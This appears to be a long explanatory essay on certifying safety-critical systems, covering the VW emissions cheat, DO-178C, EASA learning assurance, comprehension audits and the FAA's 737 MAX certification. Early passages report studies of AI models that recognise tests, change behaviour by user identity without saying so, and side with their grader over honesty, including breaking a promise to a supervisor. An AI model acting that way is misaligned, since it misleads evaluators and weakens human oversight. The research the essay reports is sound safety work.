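A chatbot's test results depend partly on how the questions are worded. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, tested whether 17 text models would admit to being AI when asked. The rate ranged from 8% to 92%. Wording explained 26–37% of the variation in the answers, while the choice of model explained only 10–18%. An evaluator who asks in just a few ways could therefore get a misleading picture of every model in the test.

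### Products that behave differently under test

Unlike a jet engine in a bird-strike test, some products can detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour.

Volkswagen sold diesel cars that polluted less during official tests than on the road. US regulators measured exhaust fumes in a laboratory, with the car on rollers and driven at a published pattern of speeds. Software in the cars used the steering wheel position, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure to work out when a test was under way. It ran the pollution controls fully during tests and cut them back on the road. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in two Volkswagens and drove them on ordinary roads. One of them emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. In September 2015 the company admitted what it had done and said that about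 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

The cars were clean in the laboratory, so more laboratory tests would not have exposed the fraud. The researchers found the problem by measuring the cars in ordinary use. The rule of three gives an upper limit for the failure rate under test conditions. If a product can detect those conditions, its failure rate elsewhere may be higher than that limit.

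AI models can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, unlike Volkswagen's software, which engineers wrote to cheat on emissions tests. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting a test in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment. Anthropic still judged the model safe, but said its test scenarios needed to be more realistic.

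Models may also respond differently depending on who seems to be asking. In *User awareness in frontier models* (Transluce, August 2026), Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models 280 user identities: 70 well-known people in AI, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 celebrities from other fields and 70 ordinary Americans. The researchers put an email address and a short note about the user where Anthropic's coding tool would normally store them. They then set four tasks unrelated to the user, including grading answers and handling requests that might be harmful.

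On average the differences were small. With the well-known AI people, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would do what it had just said it would do, and its grades were 0.11 points lower out of 10. Some individuals had much larger effects. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, its confidence in this fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious.

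The researchers then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Of these, 22 expressed less confidence with Askell, and the difference was statistically significant for 16. Some older models often mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 30% of cases. The latest Claude and GPT models in the study did so in fewer than 3%, although their behaviour still shifted. (Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%.)

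Zhong and colleagues found no obvious harm in these shifts. But many safety tests use invented people and companies, so they would miss any behaviour that depends on a real name. An auditor who checks a model's reasoning for signs that it recognised the user will now usually find none, even when the user's identity affected the answer.

In another study, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, examined whether training teaches models to please whoever grades them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on invented documents with opposite messages. One copy learned that its grader rewarded one style of programming while its users or developers preferred another, and the second copy learned the reverse. If each copy then writes in the style it believes the grader likes, the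 model is following the grader. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), explains that the researchers taught the beliefs through training instead of stating them in the prompt, because models can distrust claims in a prompt.

The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. The pattern also appeared in tests of honesty. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool, but could not finish its task without it. Whether a late version kept the promise depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. This belief affected an early version much less.

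These models were unfinished, so the results do not show how often a released model behaves this way, but they do show one way a model can score well on a safety test without being safe. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model optimizing for a good score can look identical to an honest one during grading.

### A statistical certificate for a black box

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose certifying AI systems by sampling their behaviour, without looking inside them. A public authority would first set the highest failure rate it will accept and the conditions the certificate covers. In their worked example, a car's automatic emergency brake, the conditions include glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise in the camera.

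The tester takes images that the system classifies correctly, makes many slightly altered copies of each, and records the system's confidence score for the highest-scoring wrong answer on each copy. A statistical tool checks whether these scores follow a bell curve. If they do, it uses the curve to estimate how often a wrong answer's score would cross a set threshold. The tester averages the estimates over all the images, adds a margin for sampling error, and certifies the system if the total is below the authority's limit.

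The certificate covers random disturbances of the agreed kind and size, but not deliberate attacks or unfamiliar conditions. Levy and Perl treat the certified failure rate as invalid as soon as real driving differs materially from the sampled conditions. They suggest a monitor in the car that detects the change and switches to a safe manoeuvre. The monitor would also be critical to safety, so someone would have to certify it too. A material update to the system would also require new sampling.

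Their proposal has the merit of making a regulator say in public how much risk it accepts. Levy and Perl find that no major AI law does this. But for the brake they borrow aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours, and sampling cannot reach it. They give no sample size. The formula they use for the margin of error, Hoeffding's inequality, implies that to get the margin down to one in a billion with 99% confidence, a tester needs

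n = ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples.

This testing would take about 73 years at a billion images a second. The formula is known to be conservative, and the rule of three, adjusted to 99% confidence, requires only 4.6 billion trials without a failure. But both figures are for a limit on failures per image. A camera takes many thousands of images an hour, so the same limit per hour would be much harder to meet.

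The bell curve lets the tester estimate failures too rare to observe. But the tester can learn little from a few thousand scores about the far edge of the curve, where a one-in-a-billion failure would lie. In one check on a language model, the tool's estimate was within 0.17 percentage points of the exact answer. That error is small enough for many purposes, but it is more than a million times the failure rate that Levy and Perl want to certify.

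The method is more practical for modest claims. For a limit of around one failure in 1,000, the same formula requires about 2.3 million samples, which is feasible for a camera system. Language models are harder to certify this way. When the tester adds random typing errors to a prompt, the scores often do not follow a bell curve, in which case the formal guarantee fails. The guarantee also assumes that the system responds to sampled inputs as it would to real ones. That is reasonable for a braking camera, but a language model may respond differently to inputs that look like a test.

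## Certifying how a system was built

No practical test can show that flight software fails less than once in a billion hours, so aviation regulators also rely on process assurance. They ask for evidence that the programmers built what the requirements called for and nothing else, and that other people checked the work.

The main standard is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA issued in 2011 to replace DO-178B of 1992. Regulators accept it as one of several ways to comply with their rules. *Formal Methods and DO-178C* (2012), a presentation from the avionics manufacturer Rockwell Collins, notes that regulators strictly certify an aircraft rather than its software, which is one aspect of what they examine.

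### Levels and objectives

According to *DesCert* (2022), safety engineers give each piece of software a level from A to E based on how severe its worst failure could be. The level determines how many objectives the manufacturer has to meet and how many of those must be checked by someone who didn't do the work.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives with an independent check |
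|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

Passenger entertainment is at level E, according to *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019). For the higher levels, the manufacturer must show that certain conditions, called objectives, hold. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) lists seven objectives for checking the top-level requirements alone, including that the requirements are accurate, are consistent and can be verified by testers.

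Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but 12 more independent checks. No level comes with a measured failure rate. A manufacturer that meets all 71 objectives has shown that its staff did the most demanding version of the work, but not how often the program will fail.

### One requirement, from sentence to test

Suppose an aircraft needs a warning horn, and its safety engineers assign the horn's software to level A. The horn must sound when the landing gear is not locked down and either the flaps are in the landing position or the aircraft is below 500 feet.

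DO-178 leaves the choice of working method to the manufacturer but sets objectives for each step, as *A formal experiment to assess the efficacy of certification standards* (2014) describes. Engineers first turn the high-level requirement into low-level ones. These might specify which sensors to read, how often, and what to do if two altimeters disagree. A programmer then writes the code, which might contain this line:

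`if gear_not_locked and (landing_flaps or below_500_feet): sound_horn()`

The manufacturer keeps a record linking the requirement to this line and to the tests for it. Reviewers can follow the links from the requirement to confirm that somebody implemented it, or from the line to confirm that some requirement called for it. At level D, the links do not have to reach the source code, according to *A Lean and Highly-automated Model-Based Software Development Process Based on DO-178C/DO-331* (2020).

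Testers write their tests, including the expected results, from the requirements rather than the code. *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017) describes two steps for then measuring coverage. The manufacturer checks that every requirement has tests, then uses a tool to record which parts of the code those tests ran. If some code never ran, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

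*A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) lists the test coverage required at each level. At level C, the tests must run every statement, and a single test that sounds the horn achieves this. At level B, every decision must come out both true and false, so a second test must leave the horn silent. At level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Engineers call this modified condition/decision coverage, and four tests are enough to achieve it for the horn.

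| Test | Gear not locked | Landing flaps | Below 500 feet | Horn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Sounds |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Silent |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Silent |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Sounds |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the gear, tests 1 and 3 only in the flaps, and tests 3 and 4 only in the height. Testing every combination would take eight tests. For a decision with ten conditions, it would take 1,024, but about 11 are usually enough for level A.

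Suppose the programmer typed "and" instead of "or", so that the horn sounds only if the flaps are in the landing position and the aircraft is below 500 feet. A tester could satisfy level B with one test in which all three conditions hold and one in which the gear is locked. The faulty program would pass both. Level A requires the tester to try the flaps and the height separately, and the horn then stays silent when it should sound.

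### From careful work to a safe aircraft

A certifier who accepts this evidence is inferring the system's quality from how it was built. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* describes traceability as a proxy for safety and reliability, the qualities the certifier cares about. In *Scientific Certification*, the computer scientist Rushby paraphrases manufacturers as saying that, since they cannot demonstrate how well they have done, they will "show how hard we've tried", and will try harder for critical components. Rushby finds little evidence showing which practices work, or that doing more of them is better.

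The inference can still be reasonable. Suppose a certifier is 90% sure that a program contains no dangerous faults. A program without such faults will never fail dangerously, however long it flies, so the chance of a dangerous failure during the life of a fleet is at most 10%. Littlewood and Strigini calculated about the same risk for a system that just meets the billion-hour target. If evidence about the process can justify being 90% sure, it could therefore support a claim that testing cannot establish.

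The best justification is the record of earlier software. In the talk *Explaining Software Certification*, Rushby observes that certification seems to work for passenger aircraft, trains and nuclear power, where software had caused no major calamity, though perhaps less well for medical devices. Rushby treats how and why it works as an open question. The talk predates the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight control software did what its requirements specified. DO-178C mainly addresses whether a program meets its requirements, so a manufacturer can trace and test dangerous requirements perfectly and still produce a dangerous aircraft.

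Some faults in the program itself also pass certification. In 2005 a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 pitched up sharply while climbing away from Perth, Australia, and lost much of its speed before the crew recovered. A sensor had just failed, and a software error let the flight data computer use readings from another sensor that had failed four years earlier. Rushby cites the incident as a sign that certification may not be enough without a safety culture, the habits and unwritten knowledge of a careful company, and worries that manufacturers are losing this culture as they outsource work and buy ready-made components.

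A drug regulator would want to compare programs written under the standard with similar programs written without it, all in service for years. Nobody appears to have made this comparison. The good record of airliners reflects DO-178C, cautious companies, backup systems and trained pilots, and it is hard to say how much each contributes. The record is also a weaker guide when the technology changes. Rushby thinks the approach works well in stable fields.

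### Where a neural network breaks the chain

Suppose a manufacturer trains a neural network to find the runway in pictures from a camera on the aircraft. The program that runs the network can be short. It multiplies the brightness of each pixel by stored numbers, adds up the results, and repeats this many times. A programmer can trace every line to a description of this arithmetic, but no line or stored number corresponds to the requirement to find a runway.

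The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* identifies the same break in traceability. In ordinary engineering, a designer derives detailed requirements from general ones and can explain how they fit together. In a learned system, the network takes the place of the detailed requirements, and nobody can trace its parameters back to the general requirements. A conventional failure analysis also requires engineers to list the ways a system could misbehave, which they may be unable to do for a learned system.

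Coverage measurement also stops being useful for a neural network. A single picture may run every statement in the program, and a few more will usually make each decision come out both ways. If an engineer replaced the trained numbers with random ones, the same statements would run and statement coverage would still be full, but the network could no longer find a runway.

### EASA's learning assurance

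EASA proposes to fix this by applying the same discipline to the data and the training, an approach it calls learning assurance. In a concept paper of March 2024, EASA defines learning assurance as planned and systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The resulting system must meet its requirements, work on data it was not trained on, and keep working when conditions vary.

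The developers first define the conditions in which the system will operate. For the runway camera, these are ranges for height, brightness, weather and blur from vibration, including how any range depends on another. The developers also set requirements for the data, such as how accurate the labels must be and how to establish where each picture came from.

They then collect and label pictures. To check for gaps, they can divide the operating conditions into boxes and count the pictures in each. One box might be dusk, light rain and a height between 500 and 1,000 feet. They also use statistical tests to compare the mix of pictures with the mix expected in service. EASA concedes that judging whether the set is complete usually takes extensive expert work, and that nobody can list every background a camera might see.

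The developers divide the pictures into three sets. They train the network on the first and use the second to compare versions and adjust settings. They keep the third, the test set, for the final check. For safety-related uses, the test set must not share any pictures with the other two. If the network does badly on the test set and the developers then improve the network, they may need a new test set.

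Before training, the developers also have to put a limit on how much worse the network could do in service than on its training data. EASA gives one formula from statistical learning theory:

gap < √[(d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

Here N is the number of training pictures, d measures how flexible the type of network is, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. If d is one million, N is ten million and δ is 1%, the error rate in service could be up to 55 percentage points higher than in training. Reducing the limit to one percentage point would take about 124 billion pictures. EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too loose for large networks unless developers have an unreasonable amount of data.

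EASA's alternative is to derive the limit from a large test set, but the rule of three applies again, so this takes very many trials.

After training, the developers test the network with sensor noise, fog, snow, pictures from outside its operating conditions, and pictures altered to fool it. Finally, they convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer. This can mean removing parts of it or rounding its numbers, so they have to run the test set again and check that the conversion has not changed its behaviour.

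A certifier can follow this evidence from a requirement to the pictures meant to teach the network that requirement, and from each picture back to its source, but cannot use it to see what the network learned. EASA's limits on use reflect this. It will initially accept no learned components at level A or B, and none that keep learning in service. It will accept networks that train on unlabelled data only at level D.

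### The aviation rules in late 2026

EASA is still turning these ideas into rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to particular areas of aviation. EASA published a proposed third issue of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 (EASA, 2026). According to EASA's announcement, the new issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and operations in which the human user may not be present. Comments closed on 12 August.

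The FAA expects its general regulations to be adequate for neural networks that do not change in service. Those regulations require equipment to do its job and manufacturers to keep the effects of failures acceptable. The FAA considers the existing software guidance inadequate for these networks, so for now it agrees with each company on the evidence needed for each project and records it in an issue paper. It wants to gain experience with small drones and experimental aircraft before moving on to airliners. It regards systems that keep learning in flight as a research topic.

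Companies still lack an agreed industry standard for learned systems comparable to DO-178C for ordinary software. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards in the United States and Europe, set up a joint committee in 2019 to produce one. EUROCAE opened a draft for comment in August 2025. At the time, the two organizations aimed to publish the standard in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). In early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard, ED-324, as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

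### When AI writes ordinary code

An AI system that writes conventional software poses a different problem, because an engineer could still read and trace the line of code it writes for the landing gear horn and run the same four tests. The FAA holds companies responsible for their products and for demonstrating compliance, however they produced the evidence. Under a similar EASA principle, an AI tool may not need its own approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output.

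That condition is hard to meet when there is a lot of code. At 150 lines an hour, a careful pace for code inspection, one person would need almost four working years to read a million lines. An AI system can write them far faster. A manufacturer can hire more reviewers or write less code, but it will also be tempted to let reviewers skim.

AI companies already face this pressure. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google attribute at least 75% of their new code to AI. They also quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". In leading open-source AI projects, they found that output had grown while human review comments per line had fallen.

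Independence can fail even if the paperwork is complete. Suppose one AI model misreads "or" as "and" in the requirement for the horn. If it writes the low-level requirement, the code and the tests, all three will contain the same mistake. Every link will be in place, coverage will be full and every test will pass. To find this kind of error, called a common-cause error, someone has to compare the work with the original requirement. DO-178C requires an independent check of that step at level A, but the check does little if the reviewer approves whatever the model produced.

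Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which examine the people instead of the code. Auditors choose a piece of work and question the responsible staff for up to about 90 minutes, like examiners at a thesis defence. The staff may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. At least one person has to show an adequate understanding of each important aspect of the work. If the team fails, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team has closed the gap in its understanding.

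The auditors would examine only a sample. If staff do not understand a quarter of the work, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If staff do not understand 5% of it, the auditors would need 90 audits for the same chance. The audits are better at detecting a general loss of understanding than at finding one badly understood component, which could be the critical one. A team can also understand its code and still have made a mistake. But the audits would show whether the independent reviewer that DO-178C assumes still exists. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published safety regime for frontier AI that makes such evidence a condition of further development.

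### Certifying the company

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. Bodkin and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI hold accredited certifications under it, which cover model development as well as products.

To get a certificate, a company has to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself, and correct the problems it finds. It decides which of the standard's 38 reference controls apply and justifies leaving out the others. An outside certifier then checks that these processes exist and that staff follow them. Certificates normally last three years, with a smaller audit each year.

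ISO/IEC 42001 certification examines the product less directly than DO-178C certification does. An aviation certifier can ask for the tests of one requirement in one program, while an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor might confirm that a company has a procedure for testing models before release and look at records showing that staff used it. The standard sets no score that a model must reach and no limit on how often it may give dangerous answers, so two companies with the same certificate could release models of very different safety. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, describe ISO/IEC 42001 as a standard for management systems, not a technical specification for individual AI systems, and add that certification does not automatically mean compliance with the EU's AI Act.

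Their own experiment shows why the difference matters. They rebuilt an art installation's model for recognising emotions in faces and assessed its reliability and fairness with a detailed questionnaire from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The model's training and test data had too little information about race and age to judge whether it worked equally well for different groups. Technical testing then revealed inconsistent performance, which a review of the documents alone could have missed. After they corrected these problems, the model was more accurate and met the questionnaire's criteria for reliability and fairness.

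The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is still useful to a customer who wants to know whether a company has someone responsible for AI risks and a procedure for handling complaints. It also gives a regulator a starting point for questions, but to judge whether a particular model is safe, the regulator needs evidence about that model.

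## Aircraft makers' engineers who certify on the regulator's behalf

The engineer who accepts an aircraft manufacturer's test results on behalf of the FAA is often one of the manufacturer's own employees. Ralph Nader and Wesley Smith, who published an exposé of airline regulation in 1994, complained that the agency "believes in the honor system for airline compliance". Downer thinks the FAA has little choice, because its staff cannot judge a modern airliner for themselves and have to assess the people who build it instead.

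### Judging the engineers instead of the aircraft

Downer begins by arguing that certifying an aircraft takes judgement as well as measurement. Someone has to decide what a rule means for a particular design, and the dispute over bird-strike tests shows how much experts can disagree about that. Many people in the industry also agree that a dangerous aircraft could comply with every rule and pass every test.

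Judging a machine well takes hands-on knowledge. Sociologists call this tacit knowledge, because people pick it up by doing the work and cannot fully write it down. An engineer who has spent years on one flight control system may sense that a test result looks too good, or that a calculation rests on a doubtful assumption. Someone who only reads reports about it is unlikely to develop that sense. Downer concludes that the FAA would be badly placed to assess aircraft "even with infinite resources". To get the knowledge first-hand, it would need an organisation that matched the manufacturers' own.

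The FAA therefore has to rely on the judgement of the manufacturers' engineers, who have the knowledge it lacks but not its independence. Downer argues that the agency deals with this through "second-order" regulation, in which it vouches for the engineers. Its staff may be able to tell whether an engineer is competent and honest even if they could not do that engineer's job.

To explain how an outsider can rank experts, Downer borrows a distinction from the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans. They separate the expertise needed to contribute to a field from the expertise needed to talk sensibly with those who do. FAA staff have the second kind. They deal with the manufacturer's engineers throughout a project, hear the gossip, and learn whose work other engineers respect and whether anyone who matters has doubts about a design.

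Regulators in other fields also pay attention to who does the work. One at Britain's Ministry of Defence told an interviewer that a single organisation could contain groups "you wouldn't trust to program a fruit machine" and others fit for safety-critical work. A regulator in the oil industry asked contractors not to replace key people without consulting the regulator first. In 1998 the US National Research Council advised the FAA to examine the qualifications and integrity of design organisations rather than look for problems in specific designs.

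Downer gives strong evidence that the FAA depends on manufacturers. On the Boeing 747-400, the FAA branches responsible for advanced computer systems delegated an estimated 75% to 95% of test plans. Those systems included the flight management system, which the branches' staff did not know well enough to check. Between 1980 and 1992, the number of designees under the FAA's two main branches rose by 330%, while its certification staff grew by 31%. The ratio of designees to staff rose from about 3:1 to about 11:1, and passed 30:1 in some sections that dealt with the most complex systems. GAO estimated in 1993 that designees carried out 90% to 95% of all regulatory activities.

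The claim that no budget could end this dependence is harder to support. On the 747-400, the FAA delegated least in established fields such as aircraft structures. It seems to have kept up its hands-on knowledge in an old field and fallen behind in a new one, which suggests a skills gap that money and training could at least narrow. The agency identified 23 areas where it needed specialists of its own, but had authority for only 11 posts and filled 8.

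In 2004 GAO reviewed the training records of 90 FAA certification engineers and found that 43% had received little or no technical training that directly supported certification. Many had taken courses in management and human relations instead. Downer reads this as a sign that the agency's real work is judging people, but it could just as well mean that the agency neglected technical training.

### From individual designees to company units

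Congress first authorised designees in the 1920s, and for decades they were individuals. A typical Designated Engineering Representative has 15 to 20 years' experience, holds a key technical post at the manufacturer and works on the aircraft being certified. The manufacturer usually nominates the engineer and pays most of the cost. The FAA appoints and trains the engineer and oversees the work. By 2004 there were about 13,400 designees of all kinds, including doctors who examine pilots.

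In 2003 Congress told the FAA to develop a way of certifying whole design organisations. The FAA created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) in 2005 as a result, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Delegation of Federal Aviation Administration Certification Authorities to Aviation Manufacturers* (2019). Under ODA, the FAA authorises a company to run a unit of its own staff who act for the agency. By 2019 slightly more than 80 of about 1,600 manufacturers had such units, but only 11 units could work on type certificates, which approve a design. Boeing's was one of these, and it could also do production and airworthiness certification.

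Delegation also saves the government money. In 2007 the FAA asked for the power to charge fees for certification, as other regulators do. Congress had not granted it by 2019, and the agency kept relying on designees.

In principle the FAA keeps the most important decisions. It writes the rules, designs the tests and makes the final judgement on whether a design complies. On each project it decides which findings of compliance to make itself and which to delegate to the company's unit, and it can delegate more as the project goes on. GAO concluded in 1993 that the agency was increasingly delegating tasks it used to reserve for itself.

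The FAA then has to supervise the unit. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers. The office assigned two technical staff to each Boeing programme. Its engineers, some of them new to the work, had to check the findings that the FAA had retained and also audit the unit.

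The unit also changed how designees talked to the regulator. A Boeing engineer with a doubt first had to try to resolve it inside the unit. Boeing's guidelines allowed engineers to contact the FAA directly only to clarify a documented way of showing compliance, and they then had to give the unit a summary of the conversation. Regulation as Downer describes it depends on gossip and informal doubts reaching the FAA, and these procedures made that less likely.

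### How MCAS grew

In 2012 Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX as a new version of an aircraft that the FAA had first certified in 1967. Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer that modifies a certified aircraft has to show only that the changed parts, and the parts they affect, comply with the rules.

The size and position of the MAX's new engines changed how the aircraft handled, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s. When a sensor showed the nose at too steep an angle to the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

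Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, which airline pilots rarely make. During flight tests, it found that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably at low speed when approaching a stall, the point at which the wings lose their lift, so it extended MCAS to cover this. Christopher Hart, who chaired the joint review, said the change turned MCAS from "a relatively benign system" into "a much more aggressive system".

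Boeing's safety assessment treated the loss of MCAS as a minor failure. It classed a more serious MCAS failure as hazardous, one level below catastrophic, which meant showing that its probability was no more than one in ten million. Boeing's engineers included in the calculation a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flying range at the time. The fault itself could then be as likely as 1 in 10,000 and still meet the limit:

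1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000

The review team objected that this was not the industry's standard approach. In its view, the 1 in 1,000 figure came from guidance for choosing flight tests, and the engineers should not have used it to make a failure look rarer.

The assessment also relied on pilots to counter an unwanted MCAS command. Boeing assumed that a pilot would need one second to notice the command and three more to react. At 0.27 degrees a second, MCAS would move the stabiliser just over one degree in that time, which a pilot should be able to overcome. The timing came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming and what to do about it. The team found no studies that supported the timing. The three-second figure went back to the 1960s, and a NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

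After the crashes, the FAA (2022) listed safety issues with MCAS, including its use of a single sensor, its ability to reset and issue repeated commands, and its power over the stabiliser. A pilot could therefore correct one unwanted command and then face another while the faulty sensor kept indicating that the nose was too high.

Lion Air flight 610 crashed about 12 minutes after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification* reports that investigators suspected MCAS had acted on readings from one malfunctioning sensor.

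### What the FAA knew

The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but some of its staff knew more about the system than others. The Department of Transportation's inspector general drew up a timeline of the certification (OIG, 2020) and found that Boeing had not submitted certification documents to the FAA about the changes to MCAS, including the large increase in its ability to lower the nose, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). FAA staff who took part in flight tests knew about the changes, but Courthouse News reported that the agency's certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training told the inspector general they did not.

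The documents the FAA did receive made MCAS hard to understand. Boeing had produced many of them by revising documents for the previous 737, which left the description of MCAS scattered among several files, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review. Nobody had updated the certification plans to describe the system's low-speed role. The FAA received a summary of Boeing's hazard analysis that omitted the assumptions behind it and came too late to influence the design.

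Somebody also decided to remove MCAS from the draft manual for flight crews. The FAA board that sets training requirements therefore did not fully know what the software did and could not properly judge what pilots needed to learn about it.

Meanwhile, the FAA was delegating more of the work to Boeing. It first let Boeing's unit accept about 40% of the project's certification plans, a practice that the review team did not think was common elsewhere. By 2016 it had delegated 87% of the certification, including the plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The MCAS safety documents were among the items that the FAA first kept and later delegated to Boeing.

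The review team believed that a fully informed FAA would probably have demanded a special analysis, because MCAS used the stabiliser in a new way. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, which pilots use to raise and lower the nose. The team also thought that FAA involvement would likely have led to a safer design. These are judgements about what might have happened, but they come from specialists who had spent weeks with the certification files.

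### Conflict of interest or too little engagement

Designees are paid by the manufacturer but represent the regulator. Critics of delegation attribute the 737 MAX crashes to this conflict of interest. Official inquiries before the crashes had mostly dismissed the concern, on the grounds that manufacturers want safe aircraft as much as regulators do. Downer cites the McDonnell Douglas DC-10 in support of that argument. After a string of accidents in the 1970s and 1980s, airlines cancelled their options to buy the plane, few bought its successor, and the company eventually had to merge with Boeing.

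But a company's desire to avoid a crash protects passengers only from dangers that the company recognises and takes seriously. Downer points out that manufacturers may risk the whole company on a new design, and that failing certification can be very expensive. An engineer who helped build a system is also unlikely to be its most impartial judge. GAO called growing delegation a "significant problem" in 1993, yet in 2004 it described the designee system as "not only appropriate but indispensable".

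The joint review team noted that most aviation authorities delegate, and that even extensive delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" if the FAA stays involved and supervises it properly. The team instead attributed the trouble on the MAX to the FAA knowing too little about MCAS and having too few experienced people to assess what Boeing proposed. On this view, the FAA needs more and better engineers, with earlier and clearer information.

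Some of the evidence favours this second explanation. The FAA's flight-test staff knew that MCAS had changed but did not tell the agency's certification engineers, and a conflict of interest at Boeing cannot explain that failure. The four-second assumption also drew on FAA guidance, so an independent engineer who followed that guidance might have accepted the assumption, as Boeing did.

Other evidence points to a conflict. The FAA's oversight office interviewed members of Boeing's unit and made a formal finding about undue pressure on them. In February 2021 the Department of Transportation OIG concluded that the unit's structure did not ensure that its members were adequately independent. It also found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process for the MAX, but that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.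 Boeing had knowledge that the FAA needed and the process did not convey, and a designee who could speak freely to the FAA was the obvious person to pass it on.

The MAX's recertification suggests that taking work back from designees does not remove the manufacturer's influence. When the FAA recertified the aircraft in November 2020, it kept the compliance findings for the design changes instead of delegating them, as HSToday reported. This shows that the agency could judge one system closely when it concentrated on it, which counts against the strongest form of Downer's argument. But the FAA still needed Boeing to explain how the changes affected the rest of the system. The FAA also ran simulator tests to check the failed assumption about how quickly pilots would react to an MCAS failure, and Senate Commerce Committee investigators concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced those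 tests.

A regulator could test the two explanations by having designees and FAA engineers examine the same designs without seeing each other's conclusions. If conflict of interest makes designees lenient, they should pass work that the FAA engineers would reject. If the two groups agreed whenever they had the same information, the FAA's lack of engagement would be the better explanation. The MAX reviews could not include this comparison because the FAA and Boeing did not have the same information. The reviews do show that the FAA's lack of engagement left nobody in a good position to notice if a conflict had affected the designees' judgement.

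### Reforms and the return of authority

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Elias (2021) explains in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* that the act made it unlawful to interfere with members of a company's ODA unit, whether by unduly pressuring them or by assigning them work unrelated to certification. It also required manufacturers to adopt safety management systems, which are formal company-wide procedures for finding and managing risks. The FAA had to change how it oversees ODA and update its requirements on how pilots interact with aircraft. The act also repealed parts of a 2018 law that had required the agency to speed up certification, partly by making full use of delegation.

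These measures address both explanations by protecting designees from their employer and requiring more of the FAA. The inspector general's website lists two of the 14 recommendations from the 2021 report as open. One is to update the Changed Product Rule so that it deals properly with new technology in old designs, the situation in which MCAS arose.

The FAA also stopped Boeing's unit from issuing the airworthiness certificate that each new aircraft needs. It did this for the MAX in 2019 and, because of production problems, for the 787 in 2022. After a panel came off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA limited how many MAXs Boeing could build each month.

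In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for three years from 1 June. From 29 September it again let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and the FAA issuing them in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025).

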